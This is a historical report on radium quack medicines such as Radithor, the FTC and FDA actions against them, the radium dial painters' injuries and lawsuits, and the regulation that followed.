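Officials enforcing the Food and Drugs Act went after weak products too. Before Radithor, Bailey sold tablets called Arium. ORAU's *Arium Radium Tablets (ca. 1925)* cites a 1926 government analysis that found 8.58 nanocuries (billionths of a curie) of radium in each tablet, so one bottle of Radithor held more radium than 200 tablets. Federal attorneys had packages seized in three states that June because the claims of cure were "false and fraudulent", the Sherley Amendment's test. The FDA also moved against boxes shipped to Iowa in 1930. It charged, among other things,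 that the words "Radium in Tablets" misled buyers, because its chemists had also found strychnine in the tablets.

Officials still focused on the strength of radium products even after a famous customer had died from drinking radium. In June 1932 they seized eleven jars of radium ointment from a Denver firm because the ointment contained too little radium to do what the firm claimed. ORAU's *Radium Emanation Bath Salts (ca. 1930s)* points out that a stronger ointment would have passed.

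### Bailey and his water

Bailey left Harvard after three semesters because of debt, but later claimed a Harvard degree and a doctorate from Vienna. He was sentenced to thirty days in prison for taking some 1,500 orders for a cheap car, probably with a $50 deposit on each, when his factory was an abandoned sawmill containing one box of tools. In 1918 a court fined him over "Las-I-Go for Superb Manhood", a supposed cure for impotence, and by 1922 he was selling radium.

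Radithor did contain radium, and Bailey used that to sell it. According to ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)*, he guaranteed at least one microcurie each of radium-226 and radium-228 in every half-ounce bottle and offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove otherwise, but nobody did. Radium-228, which the trade called mesothorium, decays much faster than radium-226. ATSDR's *Health Effects* gives an estimate that it is about 2.5 times as effective per microcurie at causing bone cancer. On that estimate, the two microcuries guaranteed in each bottle carried the same bone-cancer risk as about 3.5 microcuries of radium-226.

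Sources disagree about where Bailey got his radium. The Commission named the U.S. Radium Corporation in its complaint. That company's dial painters had begun to fall ill before Radithor went on sale. Roger Macklis, a physician who wrote the main histories of Radithor, names the American Radium Laboratory, a firm that ORAU could not trace. Bailey may have used both, but the complaint is the stronger evidence. It was written at the time, and Rowland reports that U.S. Radium was said to control the country's entire output of mesothorium, which Radithor contained. Bailey had also worked for the company.

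### Eben Byers

Eben Byers chaired a Pittsburgh iron-pipe company and had won the national amateur golf championship in 1906. In 1927 he fell from an upper berth on a train returning from the Yale–Harvard football game and hurt his arm. Charles Moyar, the Pittsburgh doctor who treated him, prescribed Radithor. According to Time's *Radium Drinks*, the arm hurt less and Byers felt invigorated. He sent cases to his friends and gave some to one of his horses.

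Byers began drinking Radithor in December 1927 and averaged three bottles a day for two years, stopping in 1930 when his teeth started to fall out. He then developed severe headaches and jaw pain. Joseph Steiner, a New York X-ray specialist who had seen some of the poisoned dial painters, recognised the symptoms. In September 1931 Robert Winn, the Commission's attorney, visited Byers at his mansion on Long Island. Surgeons had removed most of Byers's lower jaw and all of his upper jaw except two front teeth. He could hardly speak, and holes were forming in his skull. He died on 31 March 1932, aged 51. His friend Mary Hill had died of the same cause the previous autumn, according to Time.

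Moyar denied that radium was to blame for Byers's death, which he attributed to blood diseases and gout. He argued that he had drunk as much radium water as Byers and was healthy at 51. He may have been telling the truth about his health, because most people who took in radium suffered no recognisable harm. But a doctor with no more than a dozen radium patients at a time, none of whom had yet died, could not have known what the water did over decades.

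Estimates of how much Byers drank vary widely. *Popular Science* gives 2,800 ounces or more, a figure that probably comes from multiplying the 1,400 bottles in a 1933 autopsy paper by two ounces. ATSDR cites that bottle size from the paper, and *Time* also printed it, but the bottle in ORAU's collection holds half an ounce. The table uses half-ounce bottles with two microcuries in each.

| Basis of the estimate | Bottles | Water (ounces) | Radium swallowed (microcuries) |
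|---|---|---|---|
| Autopsy paper, 1933 | 1,400 | 700 | 2,800 |
| Three bottles a day for two years | 2,190 | 1,095 | 4,380 |
| Radium in his exhumed remains, 1965 | about 2,400 | about 1,200 | about 4,700 |

The last row uses Rowland's figures for the radium that reached Byers's blood, 349 microcuries of radium-226 and 600 of radium-228. The body absorbs about 20% of the radium swallowed, so Byers swallowed roughly 4,700 microcuries in total. That agrees well with three bottles a day, so about 1,100 ounces is a better estimate of the Radithor he drank than 2,800. Byers probably drank one in every 180 bottles that Bailey sold.

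### The Commission's case

The Federal Trade Commission issued its complaint against Bailey and his company on 5 February 1930, when Byers was just giving up the tonic. Bailey's booklets described the alpha ray as harmless, but the complaint already stated that alpha rays from swallowed radium were poisonous and caused serious disease. It also charged that Bailey had published his own books under other people's names, and that many of his medical reports concerned other radioactive waters or no radioactive water at all. His "laboratory" was where he diluted a purchased concentrate with distilled water.

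Bailey filed a defence in March 1930, and an examiner took testimony for the Commission. On 29 September 1931 Bailey asked to withdraw the defence and stopped contesting the case. The Commission issued its order on 19 December. Bailey and his company had to stop:

1. calling Radithor the outstanding achievement in the use of radioactive rays;
2. calling it the climax of thirty years' work by hundreds of scientists;
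3. claiming that the alpha ray in Radithor was not destructive;
4. publishing doctors' statements about radioactive treatment in general, unless the advertising plainly disclosed that they did not refer to Radithor;
5. publishing doctors' statements about Radithor that did not come from their own clinical experience with it;
6. claiming that radiotherapy had any of nine effects, such as raising energy output or eliminating toxic wastes;
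7. claiming that Radithor relieved any of a long list of conditions, from anaemia to wrinkles;
8. publishing advertising under the name of someone who had not written it;
9. using the company name Bailey Radium Laboratories, or otherwise claiming to make Radithor in a laboratory;
10. calling it an outstanding treatment for disorders of the endocrine glands;
11. claiming that it was harmless.

The list of conditions included necrosis, the death of tissue, which was destroying Byers's jaw. All eleven items in the order concern claims, names or authorship, although *Popular Science* reports that the Commission prohibited the marketing of Radithor. Bailey could have kept selling the same water in a bottle marked "radioactive water" without breaking the order. The order did not require him to warn anyone, recall any bottles or tell past customers they might be ill, and it did not bind his radium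 supplier or the doctors who prescribed Radithor.

### Raladam and the 1938 amendment

The order was narrow partly because the Commission's powers were limited. The 1914 law that created the agency let it stop "unfair methods of competition", so its main role was to protect honest businesses. The U.S. Supreme Court held it to that role in *Federal Trade Commission v. Raladam Co*, decided on 25 May 1931.

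Raladam sold an "obesity cure" containing dried thyroid gland, which many people could not take safely without a doctor's supervision. The Commission had ordered the company to stop calling the product scientific and to stop advertising it as a remedy without a safety warning. The Court accepted that the advertisements were dangerously misleading but ruled against the Commission because nobody had shown that they took business from a competitor. The evidence of competition was mostly a list of other "anti-fat" remedies from the American Medical Association's files and testimony from a witness who had bought five of them in Chicago drug stores. The Court did not count doctors who warned against the product as competitors, because they practiced a profession and not a trade.

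Justice George Sutherland doubted that Congress had meant to protect "the business of one knave from the unfair competition of another", though the Court did not decide that point. Under the Court's reasoning, a product could be so bad that it had no honest rival for the Commission to protect. Sutherland wrote that Congress would have to grant the Commission any wider powers it needed.

Bailey therefore had a promising defence from May 1931. The Commission would have had to prove that his claims hurt other sellers, and its complaint described those sellers only in general terms. He gave up four months later anyway. ORAU links his decision to Byers's testimony, and the dates fit, because Winn had visited Byers that same month. Bailey probably also had little business left to defend, since ORAU's evidence suggests that his company had closed by early 1931.

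Congress responded to the Raladam decision seven years later with *An Act to amend the Act creating the Federal Trade Commission* (1938), usually called the Wheeler-Lea Act. It added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to what the Commission could stop, so the Commission could act against deception of customers even if no competitor was harmed. It also made false advertising of food, drugs, devices and cosmetics unlawful. An advertisement could be false because of what it left out, including the likely consequences of using the product. The Commission could ask a court to halt an advertisement while a case was pending, and anyone who broke a final order faced a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation. Anyone who falsely advertised a product that could injure health risked a fine of up to $5,000, six months in prison or both.

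These powers would have made Radithor much harder to sell, because an advertisement that left out the risk of bone disease would have been illegal. But the amendment regulated only advertising. Congress granted the power to keep unsafe new medicines off the market in a separate drug law three months later. The amendment also exempted drug advertisements sent only to doctors, if they disclosed the formula and made no false statement of material fact. Congress evidently trusted doctors to judge such claims, although Moyar had prescribed Radithor and the Commission had the names of at least six other doctors who had used it.

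### Why the trade declined

Bailey had stopped making Radithor before the Commission's order and more than a year before Byers died, if the dates for his company are right. ORAU dates its operations from 1925 to 1930 or early 1931, and the last city directory to list it is from 1929. Rowland, however, writes that Radithor's end came after Byers's death, and ORAU itself says the order was probably the final blow.

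Bailey blamed the Depression. That explanation served his interests, but it is plausible for a product that cost a daily user $365 a year. Other pressures came at about the same time. Newspapers had covered the dying dial painters since the mid-1920s, and doctors such as Harrison Martland, the medical examiner of Essex County, New Jersey, were denouncing the internal use of radium. The American Medical Association had withdrawn its approval of devices marketed as making water radioactive. The Commission's complaint may also have frightened Bailey well before the order came. The surviving evidence doesn't show how much each of these mattered, because the causes overlapped and nobody has published Radithor's sales year by year.

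Bailey stayed in the trade after the order, which covered only "the radioactive water heretofore known as Radithor". In the early 1930s he ran three more companies selling radioactive products, Adrenoray, Bioray and Thoronator. They failed even faster than his earlier ventures, and he again blamed the Depression. By 1937 he was selling seaweed tablets for 32 diseases and conditions. The tablets contained no radium, but they got him into trouble with the FDA.

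Byers's death probably mattered more for the wider fad than for Radithor. Unlike the dial painters, who were factory workers, he was a rich and well-known customer who had taken Radithor on a doctor's advice. Even so, New York's mayor, Jimmy Walker, said "I won't stop using it" the week after Byers died, referring to the radon-charged water he drank from a device called a Radiumator.

The death also helped reformers. FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* describes how the agency included Radithor in its "Chamber of Horrors" alongside Banbar. But a few radium medicines remained on sale. FDA's *Misbranding of radium chloride solution* (1952) records the August 1951 seizure in Denver of an ampoule shipped by the U.S. Radium Corporation.

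Bailey died of bladder cancer in 1949, aged 64. Researchers exhumed him in 1970 and calculated that about 300 microcuries of radium had reached his blood, the equivalent of some 750 bottles of Radithor. He had evidently taken it himself, which would have helped him in any prosecution that had to prove he knew it was worthless. *Popular Science* attributes his death to Radithor, which is doubtful because ATSDR lists only bone cancers, certain head cancers and decay of the skeleton as unequivocal effects of radium in the body.

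### What survived in medicine

Doctors continued to treat tumours with sealed radium after the scandal. The experts who condemned radium water in 1932 did not object to applying radium from outside, for short periods, to destroy cancers. The doctor could remove that radium after treatment, whereas swallowed or injected radium stayed in the bones.

Doctors were slower to give up injections. Elgin State Hospital gave radium injections from 1931 to 1933, when the dial painters' deaths were already public. Seven of the 32 patients later developed bone cancer, head cancer or both. Doctors in the United States stopped injecting radium-226 in the mid-1930s. But from 1946, German doctors gave repeated injections of radium-224, a short-lived form, to about 2,000 adults and children with tuberculosis, the spinal disease ankylosing spondylitis and other illnesses. Researchers found 56 bone cancers in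 the patients they followed, where they would have expected fewer than one. German doctors continued to use lower doses for spondylitis until 1975. Nobody had hidden the ingredient from these doctors, and many could have read about the dial painters.

In 2013 the FDA approved an injection of radium-223, another short-lived form, for prostate cancer that has spread to the bones. The drug collects in bone, as the radium in Byers did, but its radiation kills cancer cells there and mostly fades within weeks. Before selling it, the maker had to show in a controlled trial that it helped patients live longer.

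## Luminous paint, injured workers and exposure limits

Radium paint is known to have injured many more people than Radithor, but it stayed in use for decades after the tonic was gone. Factories ended the practice of shaping paintbrushes with the lips, which had done most of the damage, and in 1941 a federal committee limited how much radium a worker's body could contain. Most of the women who fell ill from the early work received no compensation, because the deadline for suing had usually passed before anyone knew the disease existed.

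### Lip-pointing

Judge Forman described the work in *La Porte v. United States Radium Corporation* (1935), a case about a painter who started in 1917. Eighty women sat at four rows of tables in the company's plant in Orange, New Jersey. Each collected a tray of 24 watch dials and a small vial of zinc sulfide mixed with radium sulfate. She tipped the powder into a crucible the size of a thimble, stirred in gum arabic and water, and painted fourteen figures on each dial with a camel-hair brush of about thirty hairs. To get a fine line, she shaped the hairs to a point with her lips and tongue. Some women did this once for each dial and others after every figure. A painter who finished 22 to 44 trays might have put the brush in her mouth between about 500 and nearly 15,000 times a week.

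Frederick Flinn, an industrial hygienist whom the company hired in 1925, estimated how much paint the painters swallowed. He went to a factory where painters pointed their brushes on cloths, collected the cloths for a week and measured the paint in them. He concluded that a woman who pointed her brush with her lips could swallow half a gram of the ten grams of paint she used in a day.

The lawyers in the *La Porte* case used the same proportion, one part in twenty. A painter who used 40 grams a week would have swallowed two grams, each containing 8 to 33 micrograms of radium. Over eighteen months that comes to 1,300 to 5,200 micrograms, or about the same number of microcuries. The body absorbs a fifth of this, 260 to 1,040 microcuries, which is well above the 100 at which Rowland sees the risk of bone cancer start to rise. A government investigator recorded a weaker mixture, with 5 micrograms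 per gram, but even then the painter would have absorbed about 156 microcuries.

Other factories had safer methods. DeVille and Steiner (1997), in *The New Jersey Radium Dial Workers and the Dynamics of Occupational Disease*, explain that the Orange plant specialised in cheap paper dials, which needed a water-based paint and a soft brush that soon lost its shape. Plants that painted metal or enamel dals used an oil varnish, which workers could apply with a metal pen or a glass rod. The varnish also tasted bitter, which discouraged workers from licking it. In France, according to Marie Curie, workers used small sticks tipped with cotton wadding.

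The Orange paint also differed in containing mesothorium, the fast-decaying form of radium found in Radithor, which U.S. Radium added from May 1919 because it was cheaper. Much of its radiation comes in the first few years, so the women in Orange fell ill sooner than painters elsewhere. The company could then point to dozens of other factories with no sick workers.

### How doctors found the cause

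Dentists saw the disease first. Many young women in Orange had jaw infections that resisted every treatment, which local people called "jaw rot". Sharpe writes in *The New Jersey Radium Dial Painters* that many dentists refused to pull a dial painter's teeth for fear of triggering the disease. In October 1922 a physician reported one case as phosphorus poisoning, which had long destroyed the jaws of match-factory workers. Health officials inspected the plant and found no phosphorus and no violation of the law.

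Within months, in January 1923, the state chemist Martin Szamatolski wrote that he believed radium had damaged the woman's jaw. Sharpe calls this opinion unsupported but accurate, and nobody followed it up. Seven dial painters died between 1922 and 1924. Their death certificates listed causes such as syphilis, anaemia and phosphorus poisoning, and nobody performed autopsies. In September 1924 the dentist Theodor Blum described an unusual case in a journal and mentioned "radium jaw" in a footnote.

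By then the company was keeping a better-informed opinion to itself. In March 1924 it hired Cecil Drinker of Harvard, who visited the plant in April with Katherine Drinker, his wife and colleague, and William Castle. They found glowing dust all over the workroom, and the painters' skin and clothes glowed in the dark, down to their corsets. The dust was probably radioactive, because Judge Forman described a powder that already contained radium when the women received it. Sharpe suspects instead that the glow came only from zinc sulfide, which sunlight can briefly excite, because he thinks workers added the radium just before painting.

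Drinker reported to the company on 3 June 1924 that radium was probably the cause, and he recommended precautions. Arthur Roeder, the company's president, objected that other factories had no such trouble and refused to let him publish. Meanwhile, the New Jersey Department of Labor received a version of the report with more favourable findings. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard specialist in industrial disease, learned of this version through the Consumers' League, a reform group that campaigned for safer workplaces. In April 1925 she wrote to Katherine Drinker that the department's copy said "every girl is in perfect condition", and asked whether Roeder could have issued a forged report in the Drinkers' name. The Drinkers then sent the state the original and published it that August, despite the company's threat to sue.

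The state's labour commissioner ordered U.S. Radium to carry out Drinker's recommendations. Harvard School of Public Health's *Deadly occupation, forged report* (2013) attributes the plant's closure to this order, while Rowland attributes it to the difficulty of hiring after the bad publicity. Both probably contributed, but the plant had already lost most of its work. In a June 1928 letter, the company's president wrote that large customers had begun setting up their own painting shops around 1920, with U.S. Radium's help, and that by 1923 or 1924 only a handful of painters remained in Orange. The company moved to New York and kept selling paint. It told a government investigator that about 120 firms bought from it.

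Flinn taught at Columbia University and had a doctorate but no medical degree. He sought out former painters, examined them and told them their work had not harmed them. Grace Fryer had painted dials from 1917 to 1920, and her jaw was decaying. Flinn told her that her health was as good as his own, and a colleague in the room agreed. *Radium girls* (Kovarik and Neuzil, 1996) identifies this colleague as a vice president of U.S. Radium.

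In December 1926 Flinn published an article concluding that dial painting was not an industrial hazard. He reversed that conclusion in print the next year, after finding about 100 microcuries of radium in a painter from Waterbury, Connecticut, whose thigh bone had broken when she tripped. Sharpe presents him as a scientist who was persuaded by the evidence, but that is hard to reconcile with what Flinn said in private. DeVille and Steiner report that he had admitted to the Drinkers earlier in 1926 that radioactive material was involved. He also told a Consumers' League official that he helped to settle cases. The women he settled with were young and had no lawyers.

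Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, supplied the proof. In June 1925 he performed an autopsy on Edwin Leman, a company chemist who had died of anaemia, and found radioactive material in his organs. He then needed a test for living patients, and devised two with Sabin von Sochocky, the inventor of the paint. Coursey (2021), in *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*, describes them:

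- Martland held an electroscope about 18 inches above the patient's chest to detect gamma rays from inside the body.
- The patient breathed into a chamber attached to the instrument. Some of the radon that forms in the bones escapes through the lungs, so radioactive breath is a sign of radium inside the body.

Martland and von Sochocky tried the tests on Sarah Maillefer, a painter who died within days. Martland burned samples of her bone to ash and measured the radium in them. Von Sochocky, who died in 1928, also tested himself and found that his breath was more radioactive than the painters'.

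Martland got some details wrong. He thought radium settled mainly in organs such as the spleen and liver, and that specks of paint on the gums caused the jaw disease. At a meeting in October 1925, Flinn corrected him, saying that his own work had found radium mostly in the hard, calcified part of bone. Flinn was right, but this makes his article of the following year look even worse, since he had evidently known for over a year that radium stayed in bone.

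By 1929 Martland had found two cases of bone cancer among 15 deaths that he attributed to the paint. The disease is so rare that two cases were too many to be a coincidence. By 1931 he had found five cases among 18 deaths.

### The limitation period and the 1928 settlement

Under New Jersey's 1911 workers' compensation law, injured employees could collect payment without proving that their employer was at fault, but the law covered accidents, not disease. The legislature added nine diseases in 1924. Katherine Wiley of the New Jersey Consumers' League campaigned to add "radium necrosis" to the list, and the legislature did so in 1926.

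The change didn't help women who were already ill, because it did not apply to past cases. It also did little for later workers, because it covered only necrosis, the decay of bone. A painter who died of anaemia or cancer without necrosis had no claim. Workers also had to claim within a year of leaving the dangerous job, but radium usually took longer than that to make them ill. Women's Project of New Jersey (2002) credits the painters' case with helping to bring about a 1949 law that covered all industrial diseases and gave workers more time to discover them.

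The women could still bring an ordinary lawsuit, but New Jersey's limitation period gave an injured person only two years to sue, and U.S. Radium's lawyers counted from the last day at work. Most of the painters had left long before. The state's highest court had held in 1920 that even fraud by the defendant did not extend the deadline in an ordinary court. A plaintiff's only recourse was the Court of Chancery, a separate court that could forbid a defendant to rely on the deadline if the defendant's own unfair conduct had caused the delay.

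Most of the lawyers the painters approached refused their cases or wanted payment in advance, although personal injury lawyers usually worked for a share of the winnings. One lawyer settled three claims in 1926 for $9,000, $3,000 and $1,000 and took no more cases. With the League's help, Grace Fryer, Katherine Schaub, Edna Hussman and the sisters Quinta McDonald and Albina Larice found Raymond Berry, a young Harvard graduate, who sued in May 1927 for $250,000 for each of them. McDonald and Larice's sister, Amelia Maggia, had died in 1922, supposedly of syphilis. In October 1927 doctors exhumed her body and found 48.4 micrograms of radium in it.

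Berry also needed to show that the living women were radioactive. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who had worked for both the Bureau of Standards and U.S. Radium, tested their breath in November 1927. Her electroscope discharged at least twice as fast as normal. In court the company's lawyer pointed out that she was now a housewife with small children and pressed her to admit that the amounts were tiny. Flinn and two others tested the women for the company in April 1928 and found no radioactivity. Critics said Flinn had held the instrument two or three feet away, or kept a table in between. Hughes then had each woman blow on a clean zinc sulfide screen under a microscope, and the screen flashed, just as the paint did. In November 1928, after the case ended, the company's own experts tested the women again with the medical physicist Gioacchino Failla, who found all five radioactive.

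The hearings in the Court of Chancery began in January 1928. In April the judge postponed the rest until September because some of the company's witnesses would be away. By then two of the women were bedridden, and doctors expected all five to die soon. Berry found other lawyers willing to give up their earlier court dates, but the judge refused to move the hearings.

Hamilton had prepared for this the previous summer by writing to Walter Lippmann, editor of the *New York World*, who had helped her in an earlier dispute over leaded petrol. Lippmann now called the delay a "damnable travesty of justice". When Flinn told reporters that the women might survive, Lippmann attacked the company again for making them prove that they were dying. The court rescheduled the trial for June.

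The two sides settled days before the trial began. Each woman received $10,000, plus $600 a year for as long as a panel of three doctors found that she was suffering from radium poisoning. The company also paid their future medical costs and up to $7,500 in total for the past costs of all five. It admitted no liability. A federal judge, William Clark, had offered to mediate, and Berry later heard that Clark owned shares in U.S. Radium.

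The doctors' forecasts were too pessimistic. According to Sharpe, one woman died in 1929, two in 1933, one in 1938 and the last in 1946. The press had won the women a settlement that the law might have denied them, but it was a fraction of what they had asked for and did not change the two-year rule. Two weeks after the settlement, the company's president wrote to New York City's health commissioner that "we had a perfect defense". He also complained that the firm had hired "cripples" as an act of kindness and that people now blamed radium for whatever those workers had suffered from.

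### Why the company came out ahead

By DeVille and Steiner's count, fewer than a dozen of the more than 800 women who worked at the Orange plant between 1917 and 1923 received any compensation. They explain this with the legal scholar Marc Galanter's distinction between people who go to court once and "repeat players", who expect many similar cases. A dying painter needs the money from her own case, while a company with hundreds of possible claimants cares more about the rule that will govern all of them. The company can therefore afford to settle generously to avoid a bad ruling and wait for a weaker opponent.

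U.S. Radium's conduct fits this pattern. It settled with the five women, who had public sympathy and a capable lawyer. In 1930 it settled another of Berry's cases, Mae Canfield's, paying her $3,500, her husband $1,000 and Berry $4,000. In return, Berry promised never again to take part in a case against the company or give anyone information for one. He had freely advised other lawyers until then, but afterwards he turned them away. Wiley recalled that other lawyers tried to sue but did not succeed. The company kept the same law firms throughout, and had detectives look into the private life of Ethel Metz, who had sued in 1929.

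The company finally fought a case to judgment against Vincent La Porte, whose wife Irene had painted dials in 1917 and 1918 and for a few weeks in 1920. She was well until 1927, when she began to fear radium poisoning, but her dentist reassured her. Martland diagnosed the disease in October 1930, and she died of bone cancer the following June. The company calculated that her right to sue had expired in 1922, two years before anyone there suspected the paint.

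Judge Forman ruled for the company in December 1935. He found that neither the company nor medical science had known of the hazard before 1924, so the company could not have hidden it from Irene La Porte while she still had time to sue. He added that by 1935 the same working methods would be "not merely negligent but criminal", and that only new legislation could protect people in her position. DeVille and Steiner know of no suit or settlement over the Orange plant after this ruling.

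Whether the company was ignorant is still in dispute. Kovarik and Neuzil write that one of its publications listed dozens of articles on radium's dangers, some from as early as 1906. Von Sochocky told Berry that he had known the painters were being harmed while they still worked there, but that others in the company had blocked his attempts to protect them. His account could have changed the outcome, but he died before any court heard it.

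Still, Judge Forman was probably right that scientists had not established the danger by 1920, although he never heard von Sochocky's account of what managers knew. The early warnings he reviewed were mainly about burns and other injuries from outside the body, and many doctors then recommended swallowing radium. Even Irene La Porte's own expert agreed that nothing in print before 1924 showed a danger from dial painting. The chemist Leman laughed at Drinker's warnings and later died from radium exposure. The judge was too generous about the company's later conduct, praising it for commissioning investigations without mentioning that it had suppressed Drinker's report. But those events took place in 1924 and 1925, so they could not explain why La Porte had missed a deadline in 1922.

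The limitation rule probably mattered more than the company's tactics. Clever settlements kept the question out of court for seven years, but the company would have had much less to protect under a rule that started the limitation period when a patient learned the cause of her illness. Courts later adopted such a rule. Sharpe says bankruptcy also prevented payments, but that seems doubtful because U.S. Radium was employing dial workers in Bloomsburg, Pennsylvania, after the Second World War.

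### The Illinois cases

The Radium Dial Company of Ottawa, Illinois, told its painters that mesothorium had caused the illnesses in New Jersey and that its own radium-only paint was safe. A company officer had told a government investigator in 1925 that it was practically impossible to stop the women from tipping brushes in their mouths. Pure radium paint took longer to make people ill, but by the late 1920s and early 1930s the Ottawa painters had the same symptoms as those in New Jersey.

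The Library of Congress's *Radium Girls* follows the case of Catherine Donohue, who painted dials in Ottawa in the 1920s. She and others tried to sue in 1935, but a limitation period stopped them too. In 1936 Illinois passed a new occupational diseases law that let workers take claims for poisoning at work to the state's Industrial Commission. The Ottawa women's case reached the commission in July 1937, two days after Leonard Grossman became their lawyer. By then the company had closed its Ottawa plant and opened one in New York, and it argued that the earlier company no longer existed.

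Donohue collapsed at a hearing and gave the rest of her evidence from her bed. The commission decided in the women's favour in 1938. The company appealed repeatedly, and Donohue died that July, the day after its latest appeal. In October 1939 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the award standing. Irene La Porte's husband had lost his case, and the Illinois women needed a new statute and a different kind of tribunal to win theirs.

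### The 1941 limit

None of these cases ended the production of radium dials. Factories ended lip-pointing in the mid-1920s, partly under pressure from state labour and health agencies. In December 1928 the Surgeon General held a conference on radium at the request of Hamilton, the Consumers' League and the medical examiners of New York and New Jersey. The conference set up committees to study the factories and recommend precautions. Public Health Service investigators measured workers in 1929 and 1930, but did not publish their full results until 1933.

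They compared workers who had started before 1927 with those who had started later. The highest amount was 11.3 micrograms in the earlier group and 3.5 in the later group, most of whom had presumably never pointed a brush with their lips. Ending lip-pointing had removed the worst exposure, but workers were still taking in radium, and the investigators made 28 recommendations for reducing the hazard. The Labor Department's 1929 report noted that newer ways of applying paint without a brush put less radium in workers' mouths but required each worker to handle twice as much, which exposed them to more radiation from outside the body.

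The approach of war made a numerical limit urgent because the armed forces wanted luminous dials for aircraft, ships and gun sights. By 1940 the physicist Robley Evans, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had reliably measured 27 people who carried radium. He added the radon in their breath to the radon that decayed inside them, which he estimated from gamma rays. A committee of nine advising the National Bureau of Standards, with Martland, Flinn, Failla and Evans among its members, reviewed the results:

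| Radium in the body (microcuries) | People | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 7 | No symptoms |
| 1.2 to 23 | 20 | All had symptoms |

The committee set the limit at 0.1 microcurie, a fifth of the highest amount that had caused no visible harm. Coursey adds that the members chose a level they would be comfortable with if their own wives and daughters were the workers, a reason they left out of the published handbook. A German researcher had earlier suggested limits of 10 or 1 microgram. A limit of 10 would have allowed workers to carry as much radium as some people who were already ill.

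The limit was stricter than it looks because most of the 27 people had carried their radium for decades and had lost nearly all of the original dose. According to the Elgin hospital curve, which scientists worked out later, someone with 0.5 microcurie left after twenty years would have absorbed roughly 95 microcuries in a single dose and still held almost 9 a month later. Under the new rule a worker could never hold more than 0.1, even in the first month, so the real margin was closer to ninetyfold than fivefold. This is only an approximation, because painters took in radium over months or years. Rowland puts the margin at between tenfold and a hundredfold.

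The committee was still relying on very few people. If those low levels eventually made one person in three ill, seven people would all stay well by chance about 6% of the time. The members also could not know how many cancers would appear after 1941. Later experience suggests that they chose well.

### What the health studies found

Wartime demand brought a surge of new workers. Of the dial workers the Argonne researchers identified but never measured for radium, 35 started between 1935 and 1939 and 804 between 1940 and 1944. The wartime hires they did measure had taken in no more radium than workers hired in the years before the war.

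Researchers at MIT, Argonne and a separate New Jersey project followed the early workers for decades, and Argonne eventually took over all the studies. By the end of 1990 it had measurements for 2,403 people, including patients who had received radium from doctors. It had identified 4,133 people who had worked in the dial industry, 88% of them women, and had measured just under half of the women. On average, dial painters had absorbed over ten times as much radium as colleagues who only handled the finished dials.

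Sharpe examined 252 death certificates of New Jersey radium workers from 1922 to 1966. The table gives the deaths he lists from cancer and from the early forms of radium poisoning.

| Years | Anaemia, bone decay or infection | Bone cancer | Other cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922–1930 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 1931–1940 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 1941–1950 | 1 | 3 | 19 |
| 1951–1960 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| 1961–1966 | 0 | 2 | 25 |

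Quick deaths had nearly stopped by 1940, but the last two bone cancers came about forty years after the plant closed. Most of the other cancers were probably ones that older people ordinarily get, except for at least five in the sinuses, where radon collects.

Rowland reports that Argonne knew of no cancer caused by radium in anyone who entered the industry after 1925. This is good evidence that ending lip-pointing and controlling exposure worked, but the files list 1,533 workers from the Bloomsburg plant who were never measured. The Department of Energy also ended the programme in 1993, when more than 1,000 of the measured people were still alive.

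The painters' injuries also helped protect workers on the wartime atomic bomb project. Nuclear Museum quotes an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that ran the nuclear programme after the war, who believed that without those injuries the project's managers could reasonably have rejected strict precautions for thousands of workers.

### Substitutes and late federal control

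Better materials eventually replaced radium paint. The paint's main advantage was that radium stays radioactive for millennia, but this had never been much use in a watch. The alpha particles gradually destroyed the zinc sulfide that glowed, so the dial went dark within years.

In the 1960s manufacturers switched mainly to tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen made in nuclear reactors. Its radiation is too weak to pass through a watch glass or the outer layer of skin, and the body gets rid of most of the tritium it absorbs within weeks. In the 1990s watchmakers switched to non-radioactive pigments such as strontium aluminate, which absorb light and release it slowly over several hours.

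The Nuclear Museum dates the last radium watches to 1968. A Harvard School of Public Health article says authorities banned radium paint in the 1960s, but the ban was probably not national, because no federal agency had general authority over radium at the time. NRC's *Radium Part II* says that when Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, it gave the agency control of isotopes made in reactors and left radium to the states. The federal government therefore regulated tritium, the safer substitute, while control of radium varied from state to state.

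State officials began asking for federal regulation of radium in the late 1960s. In 1985 the NRC, which had taken over the commission's regulatory work, asked for power over the disposal of radium waste, but Congress did not act until after the attacks of September 2001, when experts worried that terrorists might put stolen radium in a bomb. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave the NRC authority over radium-226. Chang, an NRC official, writes that the agency issued its rules in 2007 and had full oversight in every state, directly or through state regulators, by August 2009.

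## Which actors, harms and laws did the work

The three products declined at very different speeds, and the table lines up what else differed between them.

| | Patent medicines | Radium tonics (Radithor) | Luminous paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Journalists, government chemists, women's groups, the American Medical Association | The Federal Trade Commission, doctors who had seen the dial painters | Dentists and doctors, the Consumers' League, the painters |
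| Who resisted | The makers' trade association, newspapers that depended on its advertising | William Bailey, some prescribing doctors | Paint and dial companies, the experts they hired |
| What the injury looked like | Usually just an illness that continued; sometimes addiction or poisoning | Decay of the jaw and skull | Jaw decay and anaemia, later bone cancer |
| How long it took to appear | Hours for a poison; a harmless fake left no trace | Two to three years for Eben Byers | From a few years to four decades |
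| Who suffered | Anonymous buyers and their children | People who could spend a dollar a bottle, one of them famous | Young women in factories |
| Main instrument | Labelling in 1906, evidence of safety in 1938, proof of effect in 1962 | An order against false claims in 1931 | An end to lip-pointing in the 1920s, a limit on body burden in 1941 |
| What changed afterwards | Opiate remedies probably declined; useless ones sold for decades more | Radithor disappeared; Bailey sold other products | New workers stopped getting radium cancers; the paint stayed in use until the 1960s |

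### Press and reformers

Carpenter and Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), say scholars commonly hold that new regulatory laws follow scandals and disasters. They contrast this view with capture theory, which holds that industries shape regulation for their own benefit. The 1906 Act is the best case for the scandal view, because bills had failed since 1890 and this one passed the Senate within months of Samuel Hopkins Adams's articles. Capture theory also explains part of it. Law and Libecap found that producers, officials and reformers all tried to shape the law to their own advantage, but none got quite what they expected because none controlled the agency or the courts afterwards.

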